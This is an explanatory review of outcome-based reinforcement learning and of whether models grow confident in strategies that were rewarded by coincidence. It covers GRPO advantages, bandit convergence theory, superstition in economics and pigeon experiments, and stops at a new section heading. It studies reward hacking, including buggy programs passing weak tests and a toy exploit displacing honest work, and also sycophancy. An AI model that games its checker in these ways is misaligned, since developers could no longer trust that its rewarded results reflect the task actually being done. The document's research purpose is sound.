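# Outcome-based reinforcement learning and confidence in strategies that worked by coincidence

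## What outcome-based training does, and what counts as a coincidence

Outcome-based reinforcement learning trains AI models, chiefly language models, by trial and error. The model attempts a task, a checker scores the final result, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more likely. Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025), in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, describe such methods as rewarding correct final answers even when nobody supervises the steps in between. Developers use these methods mostly where a program can score the result, by comparing a mathematical answer with an answer key or by running code against tests. Scoring by program is cheap and needs no human graders. According to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of scoring errors, most open reasoning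 models now rely on this kind of training.

The outcome reward depends only on the final result, not on how the model reached it. Suppose a model has to simplify 16/64 and does it by striking out the 6 on top and the 6 below, which leaves 1/4. This method is invalid, even though the answer is right, because it would also wrongly turn 13/36 into 1/6. But the checker compares only the final answer with the key, so the attempt earns full reward, and training makes the model slightly more likely to strike out digits again.

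After that, training on fractions like 13/36, where the trick fails, may penalize the trick until the model stops using it. Or the reward may make the model use the trick more often, which earns more reward on the problems where it works, until the model rarely tries anything else.

### One training step

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The model's policy is the full set of these probabilities across all the situations it might face. An attempt is one complete answer that the model samples from its policy and the checker scores.

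*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced the training method that most of the experiments on this question use, Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. For each problem the model samples a group of attempts (64 of them in the original work) and the checker scores each one. The algorithm then subtracts the group's average score from each individual score. The difference is the attempt's advantage, which measures how much better the attempt did than its peers at the same problem:

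$$A_i = r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)$$

Here $r_i$ is the score of attempt $i$ and $G$ is the size of the group. The algorithm then raises the probability of the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage and lowers it for tokens in attempts with a negative one.

A model might make four attempts to simplify 16/64. One divides top and bottom by 16 and gets 1/4. Another strikes out the sixes and also gets 1/4. The other two make arithmetic errors and get 1/5 and 2/7. The scores are 1, 1, 0 and 0, and subtracting their average of 0.5 gives advantages of +0.5, +0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. The original form of GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the scores, which is 0.5 here, so the advantages become +1 and −1. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits this division. Both versions give striking out the sixes, which worked by luck, the same advantage as the valid method.

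Every token in an attempt also gets the same advantage, so the line "cancel the sixes" gets as much credit for the correct answer as the rest of the attempt. *DeepSeekMath* describes an alternative that scores each reasoning step and could in principle penalize that line, but it requires another model to judge the steps.

The subtraction makes every advantage zero when all the attempts in a group get the same score, so the model learns nothing from that group. It also gives a success a larger advantage when fewer attempts in the group succeed. If the digit-striking attempt had been the only one of the four to score, the average would have been 0.25 and its advantage +0.75. So a lucky answer is reinforced most on hard problems, where the model also has few sound solutions to compete with it. Gupta and Joshi conclude, from a mathematical analysis of GRPO that holds for any pass-or-fail reward,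 that the method amplifies whatever the checker accepts, including what it accepts by mistake.

### Where coincidences come from

A coincidental strategy is one that earned reward in training for reasons that do not hold in general. This can happen in at least four ways, which differ in whether more training would expose the coincidence.

The simplest kind of coincidence is chance in the outcome itself. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) uses a small puzzle world where the odds can be calculated exactly. An agent faces a locked chest with a key and a hammer beside it. On a normal chest, the key works 80% of the time. On 5% of chests, the lock has changed and only the hammer works. After the key fails twice, Bayes' rule puts the chance of a changed lock at 57%, so the agent should switch to the hammer. An agent that tries the key a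 third time will still succeed about 35 times in 100, and training will reward each of those successes. But the hammer would succeed 57 times in 100, and because chance affects each attempt independently, the average over many attempts favors the hammer.

Random scoring errors work similarly. If a checker accepts a fifth of wrong answers at random and rejects a tenth of right ones, right answers earn 0.9 on average and wrong ones 0.2, so training still favors right answers, but by a smaller margin. Gupta and Joshi conclude that such errors mostly slow learning, although they can also lower final accuracy under a fixed training budget.

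The sixes in 16/64 are a case of errors that happen to cancel. No luck is involved once the model has chosen its method: on this problem the trick gives 1/4 every time, and a thousand repetitions would reward it a thousand times. Other problems expose it. More data averages this kind of coincidence out, provided the data is varied enough for the errors to stop canceling. (Whether to call the rewarded attempt a scoring error at all depends, as Gupta and Joshi note, on whether the designer wanted valid reasoning or only a correct answer. If valid reasoning, it is a false positive.)

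A shortcut relies on a feature that goes with success only in the training tasks, so variety within those tasks doesn't expose it. Striking out the shared digit works for 16/64, and it also happens to work for 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98. If a training set contained only these four fractions, the trick would succeed every time, and more data from the same source would only confirm it. Whether a strategy counts as coincidental therefore depends on both the strategy and the tasks, and nobody can determine it from the training rewards alone.

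That leaves flaws in the checker. Earning reward through such a flaw, without doing the intended task, is reward hacking, though the model need not have gone looking for it. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied a public set of Python exercises with about three tests each. A wrong program that slips past three weak tests slips past them on every attempt, which makes the error a standing reward for that particular program. When Zhang audited 2,821 programs that had earned reward but failed a much larger set of tests, about 48% turned out to contain real bugs. (Many of the rest failed because of quirks in the larger test set.)

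More data of the same kind does not correct a systematic error. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted flaws in the scoring of arithmetic problems. When the checker accepted any answer within a set distance of the true one, nearly all the wrong answers were passing by about step 50, after which there was little left to learn from. The training run may not reveal the problem either. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows that the observations available during this kind of training are in general not enough to detect accepted errors, let alone to guarantee removing them without also losing correct responses. That requires outside information, such as an audit of the answers.

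Even when a coincidence does not average out, training can keep rewarding it without entrenching it. In Zhang's experiment, the share of rewarded wrong programs did not rise over 400 training steps, and a model trained on the weak tests finished only 0.2 percentage points behind one trained on the stronger tests. Samples from the untrained model already contained the same wrong outputs. The models were small (1 to 1.5 billion parameters) and the runs were short, so these results may not apply to larger models or longer runs.

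Chance averages out over many attempts, but averaging can favor the better strategy only if the model keeps trying it, and a policy that has narrowed too far may not. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues made the switch to the hammer very rare (1 in 232 decisions or fewer) in the games their models first learned from. The models did not learn to switch in any of 90 training runs. Using the key kept earning the usual rewards, and the small probability of switching fell by a further quarter to a half.

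### What confidence could mean

"Confident" has at least four meanings in this literature.

Confidence can mean several things. One is a concentrated policy, which researchers measure with entropy. Entropy is zero when the policy is certain to make a single choice, and it rises as the policy spreads its probability more widely. Another is high probability on one final answer, which researchers can estimate by asking the same question many times and counting how often that answer comes back. Confidence can also mean what a model states, as when it reports that it is 95% sure, or its reluctance to change course after contrary evidence.

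It is tempting to treat these as four readings of one dial. They aren't. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, sampled 32 responses per question from ProRL, a small reasoning model with an unusually long course of GRPO behind it, and from the model it started as. The average entropy of its token choices had risen, from 0.44 to 0.52, while the entropy of its final answers had fallen from 1.30 to 0.66. Word by word the model had become less certain, and it was nonetheless converging on fewer answers. (Other models in the same comparison became more concentrated on both measures.)

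A model's stated confidence can be a poor guide to whether its answer is correct. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) asked models a question, asked how confident they were, and later let them stand by the answer or withdraw it. In the four models without a reasoning phase, stated confidence was higher for a randomly chosen right answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one only 51% to 68% of the time, depending on the model and test. For confidence that Kumaran computed from the answer's token probabilities, the range was 62% to 80%. Stated confidence did predict rather well whether the model would later stand by its answer. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) found that which of the two signals looks better can also depend on how they are measured, even for identical answers, so a study's confidence results are hard to interpret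 unless it says which kind it measured.

Reluctance to change is the hardest to see from outside, because it does not show in the current answer. *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coin of unknown bias. An ideal observer who has seen one head in two tosses predicts heads with probability 0.5, and so does one who has seen twenty heads in forty. If the next toss is heads, the first observer's prediction rises to 0.60, while the second's rises only to 0.51.

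In the chest puzzle, outcome-based training made the model less likely to switch strategies when persisting was the better choice and more likely to switch when the evidence favored it. For the reliable chests, the probability of switching to the hammer fell from 22% to 10% after one failure and rose from 56% to 77% after two. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues call the result decisive rather than stubborn. The policy became more concentrated at both points, so someone who measured only its entropy might well have drawn the wrong conclusion about the model's stubbornness.

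### A question that evidence can answer

Training is meant to make a model more certain of correct answers. ProRL's answers became more concentrated while its accuracy rose from 54.5% to 65.4%. But a model can also become more certain of wrong answers. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) reports that final answers became less varied even on questions that the original model almost never got right, and that on the harder ones the trained model often settled on incorrect responses. This result alone does not show whether a rewarded coincidence was responsible.

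Researchers also need to compare models before and after training, because some stubbornness is unrelated to lucky rewards. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) reports that models that can see their own earlier answer tend to keep it even when they get opposing advice.

Suppose a strategy earns reward in training for reasons that do not hold in general. The question is whether, as outcome-based training goes on, the model becomes more confident in that strategy, in any of the four senses, than it was before training and than a copy trained with a sound reward would be.

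If the answer is yes, the probability of the coincidental strategy should rise with further training, including on new tasks where it fails. Alternatives should disappear from the model's samples. Stated confidence should rise faster than accuracy, and the model should need more contrary evidence, or more corrective training, before it abandons the strategy. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) provides some support for the last prediction. In all three environments tested, ordinary reinforcement learning made agents more likely to persist with the old task's action after the experimenters had replaced the task.

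If the answer is no, failures elsewhere should make the model use the strategy less often, or at least no more often than before training. The model's confidence should grow mainly where it is right, and the model should adjust when the evidence changes, as it did with the hammer.

A model might always simplify 16/64 by striking out the sixes and still answer correctly, if asked, that digits cannot be cancelled that way. Outcome reward acts directly on what the model does. Experimenters have to test separately whether it also changes what the model asserts and how firmly, because evidence that training reinforced a strategy would not show that the model holds the false belief behind it.

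## Mathematical results on when a lucky success becomes permanent

Mathematicians usually study this question in a bandit, a problem in which a learner repeatedly chooses from a fixed set of actions and sees only the reward of the action it chose. Bandits are far simpler than language models, but they let mathematicians calculate exactly how probable a coincidental strategy becomes and whether the learner can still abandon it.

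### When both choices always pay

Suppose a learner trains only on the four fractions for which striking out the shared digit works. It can either divide the top and bottom by a common factor or strike out the digit, and both methods earn full reward every time.

Suppose also that the learner uses the linear reward-inaction rule, which moves the probability of a choice a fixed fraction $a$ of the way to 1 when that choice is rewarded and changes nothing when it isn't. Lamberton, Pagès and Tarrès (2004), in *When can the two-armed bandit algorithm be trusted?*, trace the rule to mathematical psychology and, independently, to engineering research on learning automata, simple devices that adjust their choices according to past success.

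Let $x$ be the probability of dividing. With probability $x$ the learner divides, and $x$ then rises by $a(1-x)$. With probability $1-x$ it strikes out digits, and $x$ falls by $ax$. The expected change is

$$x \cdot a(1-x) - (1-x) \cdot ax = 0$$

Averaged over many runs, training leaves the probability where it started, but it changes within each run. The product $x(1-x)$ measures how undecided the learner is, since it is zero only when $x$ is 0 or 1. Each attempt multiplies the product's expected value by $1-a^2$, so that value halves about every 69 attempts with $a = 0.1$ and every two or three with $a = 0.5$. Lamberton and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, a run ends with the learner certain of one method. Because the average doesn't change, the proportion of runs that end in certainty about a method equals that method's starting probability. If the learner begins by striking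 out digits 20% of the time, one run in five ends with the learner always striking out digits.

A lucky streak at the start often explains this when the steps are large, but rarely when they are small. Starting from equal shares with $a = 0.5$, the learner strikes out digits on the first attempt with probability 1/2, on the second with probability 3/4, on the third with probability 7/8, and so on. The product of these probabilities is about 0.29, so in 29% of runs the learner never tries dividing. With $a = 0.1$, this happens in only 0.3% of runs. Half of the runs still end with the learner striking out digits, because the starting share was a half, but in nearly all of those runs the learner tried both methods and both succeeded.

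Smaller steps do help when the sound action succeeds more often. Suppose dividing always works and striking out digits works half the time. Lamberton and colleagues derive a lower bound on the chance of ending up with the worse action, $(1-x)^{1/(pa)}$, where $p$ is the worse action's success rate. From equal shares, the bound is 6.25% for $a = 0.5$ and about one in a million for $a = 0.1$. If the steps shrink at the right pace, for example to $1/(n+1)$ at the $n$th attempt, the learner is certain to end up with the better action. If both actions succeed equally often, the learner instead settles on a random mixture of the two with the same shrinking steps.

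Fixed steps are dangerous because the learner has no randomness left at the end points, where it is certain of one action. It never samples the other action, so it can never receive a reward for that action. Most learning procedures keep some randomness that can move them out of a bad state.

### How fast a policy commits

The linear reward-inaction rule reinforces every success, however ordinary. Policy gradient methods, which include GRPO, reinforce an action only if its reward exceeds a baseline. The choice of baseline can determine whether the learner gets stuck.

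*Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) shows that a policy can settle on the worse of two actions, where one has a reward of 1 and the other 0. The paper uses natural policy gradient, which rescales updates by how much they change the policy's probabilities, so steps stay large even when the policy is nearly certain. With a baseline of −1, a reward of 0 still counts as better than expected, so choosing the worse action makes it more likely. At three increasing step sizes, 5%, 14% and 22% of runs settled on that action within 200 steps. This can happen with any fixed baseline below zero, but not with one between the two rewards.

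Chung and colleagues also constructed a case in which a more realistic baseline than −1 fails. It has three actions, with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0. Textbooks recommend baselines that reduce the noise in the updates, and the baseline that reduces it most can fall below 0.7. Each time the learner picks the second-best action, it then becomes more likely to pick it again, and it can become certain of that action. A strategy that works on 70% of the training tasks by coincidence would be in the same position. When they used the policy's own average reward as the baseline, which is what GRPO's group average estimates, all the runs they plotted reached the best action, though some did so slowly.

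Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, gave a general criterion based on the committal rate. This rate measures how quickly the total probability of all other actions would shrink if the learner, by chance, sampled the same action forever. If that probability shrinks like $1/t^{\alpha}$ after $t$ steps, the rate is $\alpha$. A method can be sure of reaching the best action only if its committal rate for every worse action is at most 1.

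The threshold is 1 because of how the small probabilities of trying something else add up. If $\varepsilon_t$ is the remainder at step $t$, the chance that the learner never tries anything else is the product of the terms $(1-\varepsilon_t)$. When $\varepsilon_t$ halves at every step, its sum is finite and the product stays above zero, which is where the 29% came from. When $\varepsilon_t$ shrinks only like $1/t$, the sum grows without limit, the product falls to zero, and the learner is bound to try something else eventually.

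Natural policy gradient commits exponentially fast, so its rate is infinite, and Mei and colleagues prove that it can become certain of any action at all with positive probability. Plain softmax policy gradient has a rate of exactly 1. It keeps a score $\theta_i$ for each action and converts the scores to probabilities:

$$\pi_i = \frac{e^{\theta_i}}{\sum_j e^{\theta_j}}$$

When the learner samples an action, it updates that action's score in proportion to $1-\pi_i$, where $\pi_i$ is the action's current probability. The updates shrink as $\pi_i$ approaches 1, just enough that the learner still samples the alternatives.

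The proof assumes that there is a single best action and that all rewards are positive and free of noise. Later work relaxed some of the technical restrictions. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) proved convergence to the best action with noisy rewards and a constant learning rate, and *Small steps no more* (2025) extended this to any constant learning rate. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) extended the result, under further assumptions, to actions that share features.

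These results, however, describe infinitely long training, and plain softmax can stay near a poor action for a very long time. Mei and colleagues prove that, without outside information, no method in a broad class can both guarantee reaching the best action and learn quickly. They also note that researchers often interpret PPO, the older algorithm from which GRPO takes its update rule, as a form of natural policy gradient. If that interpretation is right, the guarantee for plain softmax may not cover the methods that developers use.

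One practical answer is to run the fast method several times and keep the run with the highest training reward, which Mei and colleagues show can make failure as unlikely as desired. But if the coincidental strategy receives as much reward as the sound one, comparing the runs by reward cannot show which strategy each run learned.

### What happens to a tie

With two equally good strategies there is no single best action, so the convergence results above leave open which one wins. The softmax equations settle it. Ignoring sampling noise, each score changes at the rate

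$$\frac{d\theta_i}{dt} = \pi_i\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

where $r_i$ is the reward of strategy $i$ and $\bar r$ is the policy's average reward. A strategy gains if it does better than average, and it gains more if the policy uses it more. Now let strategies 1 and 2 both earn $r^*$, the highest reward available. Under softmax, the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities is $\theta_1 - \theta_2$, so subtracting one equation from the other gives

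$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{\pi_1}{\pi_2} = (r^* - \bar r)\,(\pi_1 - \pi_2)$$

The first factor is positive as long as the policy still sometimes does something worse, and the second is positive if strategy 1 is ahead. So the strategy that starts ahead pulls further ahead, even though both earn the same reward.

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues appear to have been the first to prove this, in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026). They treat a model as a weighted mixture of fixed policies and let training adjust only the weights. If the rewards are not all equal, the weight of every policy that earns less than the maximum goes to zero, and any initial imbalance among the policies that earn the maximum grows.

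The fractions show how large the effect can be. Suppose the learner at first strikes out digits in 30% of its attempts, divides in 20% and makes an error in the remaining 50%. Solving the equations for the moments at which failures have fallen to a given level gives:

| Failed attempts | Striking out digits | Dividing |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 20% |
| 10% | 62% | 28% |
| 1% | 82% | 17% |
| 0.1% | 93% | 7% |

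Dividing becomes more common at first, as failures become rarer. It then becomes less common, even though it has never produced a wrong answer. The later rows take a long time to reach because each tenfold drop in failures needs roughly ten times as much training as the previous one.

Once every attempt succeeds, $\bar r$ equals $r^*$, so the first factor is zero and the ratio stops changing. In GRPO this happens one group at a time, because all advantages are zero in a group where every attempt succeeds. With groups of 64, just over half of all groups contain no failure when 1% of attempts fail, and about 94% contain none when 0.1% fail. Dividing by the standard deviation, as the original GRPO does, makes the updates from the remaining groups larger. The linear reward-inaction rule does not stop in this way, so it continues to complete certainty when every attempt succeeds. Even where the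 updates do stop, the policy does not recover what it has already lost. They also stop separately for each problem, so a trick that the model uses on many problems can still be reinforced by the harder ones, where some attempts fail.

Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) reach similar conclusions for GRPO in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*. If a policy puts all its probability on answers that the checker accepts, the objective doesn't depend on how that probability is distributed, so a policy that always gives the same accepted answer scores as well as one that gives a hundred different ones. Before that point, chance differences in sampling can make a policy favor one accepted answer even when all started out equally likely. This happened in their simulation, where one accepted answer turned up more often by chance and GRPO amplified it until it had displaced the others. They call these solutions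 "correct", but the mathematics depends only on the checker's verdict, so the results also apply to false positives.

They also argue that the loss becomes irreversible once a strategy's probability falls well below $1/K$, where $K$ is the number of attempts in a group. This slightly overstates the case, because recovery is still possible, though slow and uncertain. In groups of 64, a strategy with a probability of 0.1% still appears in about 6% of groups, and when it succeeds, it gets the same advantage as any other success.

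A tie is also easy to upset. Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, proves that where several actions are equally good, a tiny change in the rewards can make the optimal policy jump from one action to another. (Adding a bonus for entropy smooths out the jump, at the cost of a more random policy.) So a few fractions like 13/36 among the training tasks would be enough to make dividing the only optimal method. Whether the learner gets there in reasonable time depends on how much it still divides. With just these two methods left, the softmax equations give

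$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{\pi_{\text{divide}}}{\pi_{\text{strike}}} = 2\,\Delta\,\pi_{\text{divide}}\,\pi_{\text{strike}}$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference in their average rewards. A learner that still divides 20% of the time begins its recovery about eight times faster than one that divides only 2% of the time.

### When the coincidental strategy pays more

Exact ties are probably uncommon. A model that works honestly will fail some tasks, while an exploit may succeed on all of them. The research group Geodesic built a three-action toy model of this case. An honest strategy earns 0.8 on average, because the model can solve only 80% of the tasks. An exploit always earns 1, and the third action earns nothing.

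If the honest strategy and the exploit start with equal probabilities, the policy learns the exploit. If the exploit starts out much rarer, the policy learns the honest strategy first, then switches to the exploit after enough further training.

The equation for the scores explains the switch. Suppose the policy works honestly in 10% of attempts, uses the exploit in 2% and fails otherwise, for an average reward of 0.10. The honest strategy's score rises at a rate of 0.10 × 0.70 = 0.07 and the exploit's at 0.02 × 0.90 = 0.018, so the honest strategy pulls ahead. Later the policy may be honest in 97.5% of attempts and use the exploit in 2%. The additional honest work has then raised the average reward to 0.80, the same as the honest strategy's own average, so that strategy's score stops rising. The exploit's score still rises at 0.02 × 0.20 = 0.004.

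That calculation ignores sampling noise. When Geodesic simulated training with small groups and large steps, runs from the same starting point had different outcomes. Some learned the exploit early, from starting points where the noise-free calculation predicted that the policy would still be working honestly at the end of the same training period. The outcome depended heavily on luck in the first few groups. In the model's tied version, larger groups and smaller steps reduced the spread of outcomes.

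Whether an error in the reward matters also depends on what the policy was initially likely to do. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) studied softmax policies whose outputs share features to determine which outputs attract probability when the reward is imperfect. An output whose mistaken reward is below the policy's initial average reward generally attracts none. An output that the policy almost never produces has little influence, whatever its reward.

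That second result is reassuring about rare exploits only for a limited time, because the starting probability below which the theorem guarantees safety shrinks exponentially with the length of training. In the Geodesic model, too, an exploit that was rare at the start eventually took over.

The analysis is less reassuring about common, moderately successful strategies. Shang and colleagues prove that if the policy initially produces a mediocre output more often than the best one, it can drift toward the mediocre output and stay near it for an arbitrarily long time. A checker that overrates a poor strategy can therefore slow learning even if that strategy never earns the highest reward. By the same reasoning, a checker that wrongly gives a mediocre strategy almost no reward can speed up learning, which is the beneficial error in the paper's title. This is also why rewarding partly correct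 answers hurt training when the initial model was noticeably more likely to produce them than fully correct ones.

### From bandits to language models

Barzdukas and colleagues tested whether a language model can behave like their mixture of fixed policies. They used Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google, and a set of multiple-choice science questions, each labeled "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B". The questions were the same under both labels.

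The researchers first trained the model to imitate two characters. Alice introduces herself by name, answers correctly under label A and refuses under label B, while Bob does the reverse. The training data was 1,500 transcripts made from 375 questions, split equally between the two characters. Afterwards the model spoke as each character about half the time.

The model was then trained with reinforcement learning on 480 prompts, all with label A. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct, not on the name, yet the model became Alice with a probability close to 1. Its accuracy under label A rose from 40% to 63%, near the original model's 65%, while its accuracy on the same questions under label B fell from 40% to zero. When the training prompts had label B instead, the model became Bob, and its accuracy under label A fell to zero.

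The model could still answer science questions, but training had changed which character it played. It adopted Alice's refusals along with her correct answers because no training task tested the refusals. The pattern recurred in three other models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, and in a version that replaced the labels with two different sets of questions. It was slightly weaker when the characters were distinguished by whether they reasoned in English or Chinese instead of by their names. In that case, the model still occasionally answered correctly on the untrained label.

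A larger version had six labels and twenty characters, each of whom answered under three labels and refused under the other three. Training on labels A, D and F selected the one character who answered under all three. Accuracy rose to about 60% under those labels and fell to zero under B, C and E.

In all these experiments one character received more reward than the rest, so they test whether the policy with the highest reward wins, not what happens when policies tie. The last experiment comes closer to testing a tie. Barzdukas and colleagues labeled questions with years and created characters who answer questions labeled up to 2024, 2025 or 2026 and refuse later ones. These characters made up 80%, 15% and 5% of the training transcripts, respectively. Reinforcement learning on questions labeled 2025 should reward the 2025 and 2026 characters equally, since both answer them. The 2025 character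 started with three times as many transcripts as the 2026 character and ended with 81% of the probability. That leaves at most 19% for the 2026 character, a ratio of more than four to one. The lead seems to have grown, as the theorem predicts, though the transcripts are only a rough guide to the initial probabilities.

The less capable character won because it had been more common. Training on questions labeled 2026 then broke the tie, and the 2026 character rose to 96%. Accuracy on questions labeled 2027, which none of the characters would answer, stayed at zero.

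These experiments show that a language model can behave as the bandit mathematics predicts when researchers have built it to resemble a bandit. They provide much less evidence about how often this happens in ordinary training. Barzdukas and colleagues call their construction artificial and found it hard to relax all its simplifications at once. Geodesic stresses that its toy models do not prove that the same effects occur in language models.

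One obstacle is that a language model's strategies share parameters, and often most of their steps, so the model does not keep a separate score for each one. In Shang and colleagues' equations, an output's score also rises and falls with the rewards of similar outputs. A sound solution and a flawed solution to the same problem might therefore gain probability together, and a trick that fails on one problem might lose probability on others where it has always worked. Training on many tasks at once could strengthen that correction, but the Geodesic model has only one task, and the theorems about ties treat one prompt or one average reward at a time.

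Outcome reward does not favor a sound method over a coincidental one, or the reverse, when both succeed equally often. This result carries over most safely because it does not depend on the architecture. By the same mathematics, outcome reward favors sound reasoning when it succeeds more often. How fast the narrowing happens, and whether it happens at all, depends on details that a bandit leaves out. For instance, no narrowing occurred in Zhang's experiment with leaky tests.

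### Beliefs that behavior never tests

So far the learner has had probabilities but no beliefs. Economists have a theory of how false beliefs survive in people who learn from experience, and it depends on the same difficulty, that nobody observes the results of untaken actions.

Fudenberg and Levine (2009), in *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique*, call any objectively false belief a superstition. In a self-confirming equilibrium, everyone acts in the way that is best given their beliefs. Those beliefs are correct about everything that actually happens but may be wrong about what would happen if people acted differently.

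In one of their examples, a government chooses between high and low redistribution of income. Under high redistribution nobody invests, and the government's payoff is 1.5. The government believes that nobody would invest under low redistribution either, which would give it a payoff of 1. In fact people would invest, and its payoff would be 2. The government keeps redistribution high, sees that nobody invests, as it expected, and never learns that it was wrong about low redistribution.

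A false belief that encourages an action can be corrected by the results of that action. If a ruler raises taxes in the belief that this will bring in more revenue, and farmers respond by planting nothing, the revenue disappears and the ruler learns that the belief was wrong. Fudenberg and Levine conclude that superstitions that discourage an action can last longer than those that encourage one.

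How long a superstition lasts also depends on who would have to test it. Their earlier paper *Superstition and Rational Learning* (2005) discusses why the Code of Hammurabi, a Babylonian body of law, made accused people leap into a river, in the belief that the guilty would drown, when it would have been simpler to teach that lightning strikes criminals. Young people who are curious and patient would commit a few crimes, see that lightning didn't strike them, and stop believing. To test the river, someone has to make a false accusation. They can only do this after a crime, and crimes are rare as long as people believe the river drowns the guilty. An accuser therefore has little to gain from experimenting, and the belief can persist even among rational people.

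Something similar can happen in models trained by outcome reward, even if they have no explicit beliefs. Fudenberg and Levine note that learners that track only the rewards of their actions can behave in much the same way. A model can experiment only by sampling, so once it stops trying the hammer in the chest puzzle, it gets no evidence about it. In the example of the four fractions, the training tasks include no test of the strategy, however varied the model's attempts.

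A learner can also be wrong about things it observes constantly, if it cannot represent the truth. *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (2014) extends the theory to this case. The learner adopts whichever available explanation best fits the data, and its resulting actions produce data that keep that explanation the best fit. *Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to language models. In its account of sycophancy, a model that does not represent approval and accuracy as different things will agree with users, receive approval, and treat the approval as evidence that it was right. This behavior is stable under some reward schemes, while under others the model alternates between agreeing and being accurate.

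They report that models from six families matched these predictions, switching abruptly between safe and unsafe behavior as the rewards varied. This supports the theory as a description of the models' behavior. It is weaker evidence about their beliefs, because a model that had only learned to agree, without forming beliefs about the world, could behave the same way.

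## Experiments in which the right strategy is known in advance

The superstitions Fudenberg and Levine describe survive because nobody takes the action that would disprove them. Psychologists have produced a cruder kind by giving animals rewards that don't depend on their behavior. The experimenter therefore knows in advance that any strategy an animal adopts to get the reward is coincidental. Computer scientists get the same advantage by building the task themselves, which lets them check whether a trained agent has settled on the sound strategy or on one that happened to be rewarded.

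### Pigeons fed by a clock

In *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* (1948), the psychologist B. F. Skinner kept pigeons at 75% of their well-fed weight and put each one in a cage for a few minutes a day. A clock swung a food hopper into reach for five seconds at regular intervals, typically every 15 seconds, whatever the bird was doing. Six of the eight birds developed routines so distinct that two observers could agree on the number of repetitions. One bird turned counterclockwise around the cage two or three times between feedings. Another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner, and two swung their heads and bodies like pendulums.

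Skinner attributed this behavior to chance. If a bird happens to be doing something when the food arrives, it does that more often, so it is more likely to be doing the same thing at the next delivery. In much the same way, when both of its methods are always rewarded, the linear reward-inaction learner drifts toward choosing one of them with certainty.

One of Skinner's birds learned to hop from its right foot to its left. When he stopped the food, the bird hopped more than 10,000 times before it nearly stopped. The hopping returned when he resumed the food. After he extinguished it a second time, the bird began walking around the cage instead, as one would expect if chance determines which routine a bird learns.

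Ingvarsson and Fernandez (2022), in *Bridging the gap between laboratory and applied research on response‐independent schedules*, point out that nearly all of Skinner's evidence was anecdotal and that the only measurements were of one bird's steps. Skinner stood by it, writing in a later book, *Upon Further Reflection*, that he had repeated the observation many times, often as a lecture demonstration.

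Staddon and Simmelhag (1971), in *The "Superstition" Experiment*, repeated the procedure but observed the birds much more closely, recording what four pigeons did in each second between feedings over 72 to 137 daily sessions per bird. Food came every 12 seconds, or at varying intervals that averaged 8 seconds. Soon after eating, the birds turned, flapped their wings or walked along the wall, and what they did varied from bird to bird. These activities rarely coincided with food, so accidental reward could hardly have maintained them. Later in the interval, all four birds came to peck at the wall that held the feeder until the food arrived.

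The way the pecking began is stronger evidence against Skinner's explanation than the similarity of the birds' behavior. During the first few sessions, three of the four birds spent more time with their heads in the feeder opening than on anything else. Food followed this behavior more often than any other, so accidental reward should have entrenched it. Instead, the birds abruptly stopped doing it and began pecking. One bird switched between the seventh and eighth sessions, though it had never pecked in a session before. No bird gave up pecking once it had started.

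Staddon and Simmelhag suggested that pigeons peck because food triggers pecking, and that pigeons fed regularly start to peck in anticipation. They did not think this explained every case, since other laboratories had seen routines other than pecking last for a long time.

Timberlake and Lucas (1985), in *The Basis of Superstitious Behavior*, tested chance reward more directly by training a habit first. For three days they rewarded two pigeons for pecking the wall and two for turning in circles, and then they delivered food every 15 seconds regardless of what the birds did. On Skinner's account, accidental rewards should have maintained the trained habits. Both habits declined rapidly, and all four birds converged on stepping, bobbing and bumping along the feeder wall. In another experiment, the researchers withheld food for 12 sessions and then restored it, and the birds went back to their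 old behavior. Skinner's hopping bird had done the same the first time, but not the second. When the researchers withheld food whenever a bird stood near the feeder, all four birds still began by going there, and one never stopped.

Rewards had some effect in these experiments. For instance, withholding food reduced the wall behavior in three of those four birds. But Timberlake and Lucas conclude that most of what the birds did was behavior pigeons use to look for food, which regular feeding triggers. People do not seem to pick up such routines easily either. Ingvarsson and Fernandez describe an experiment in which 20 students could pull levers while points arrived on a timer, and only three developed consistent superstitions.

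A superstitious routine doesn't have to rest on a false belief either. Gomes-Ng, Cowie and Elliffe (2023), in *Is Superstitious Responding a Matter of Detectability?*, revisited Killeen's 1978 suggestion that animals behave superstitiously because something biases them toward acting, and not because they fail to detect that their actions make no difference.

For language models, the counterpart of pecking is whatever the model already tended to do before training. If a coincidental strategy becomes more common during training, the accidental rewards may have contributed little to the increase. The only way to find out is to compare the trained model with the starting model and with copies that were rewarded differently.

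### Programs that give the right output for the wrong reason

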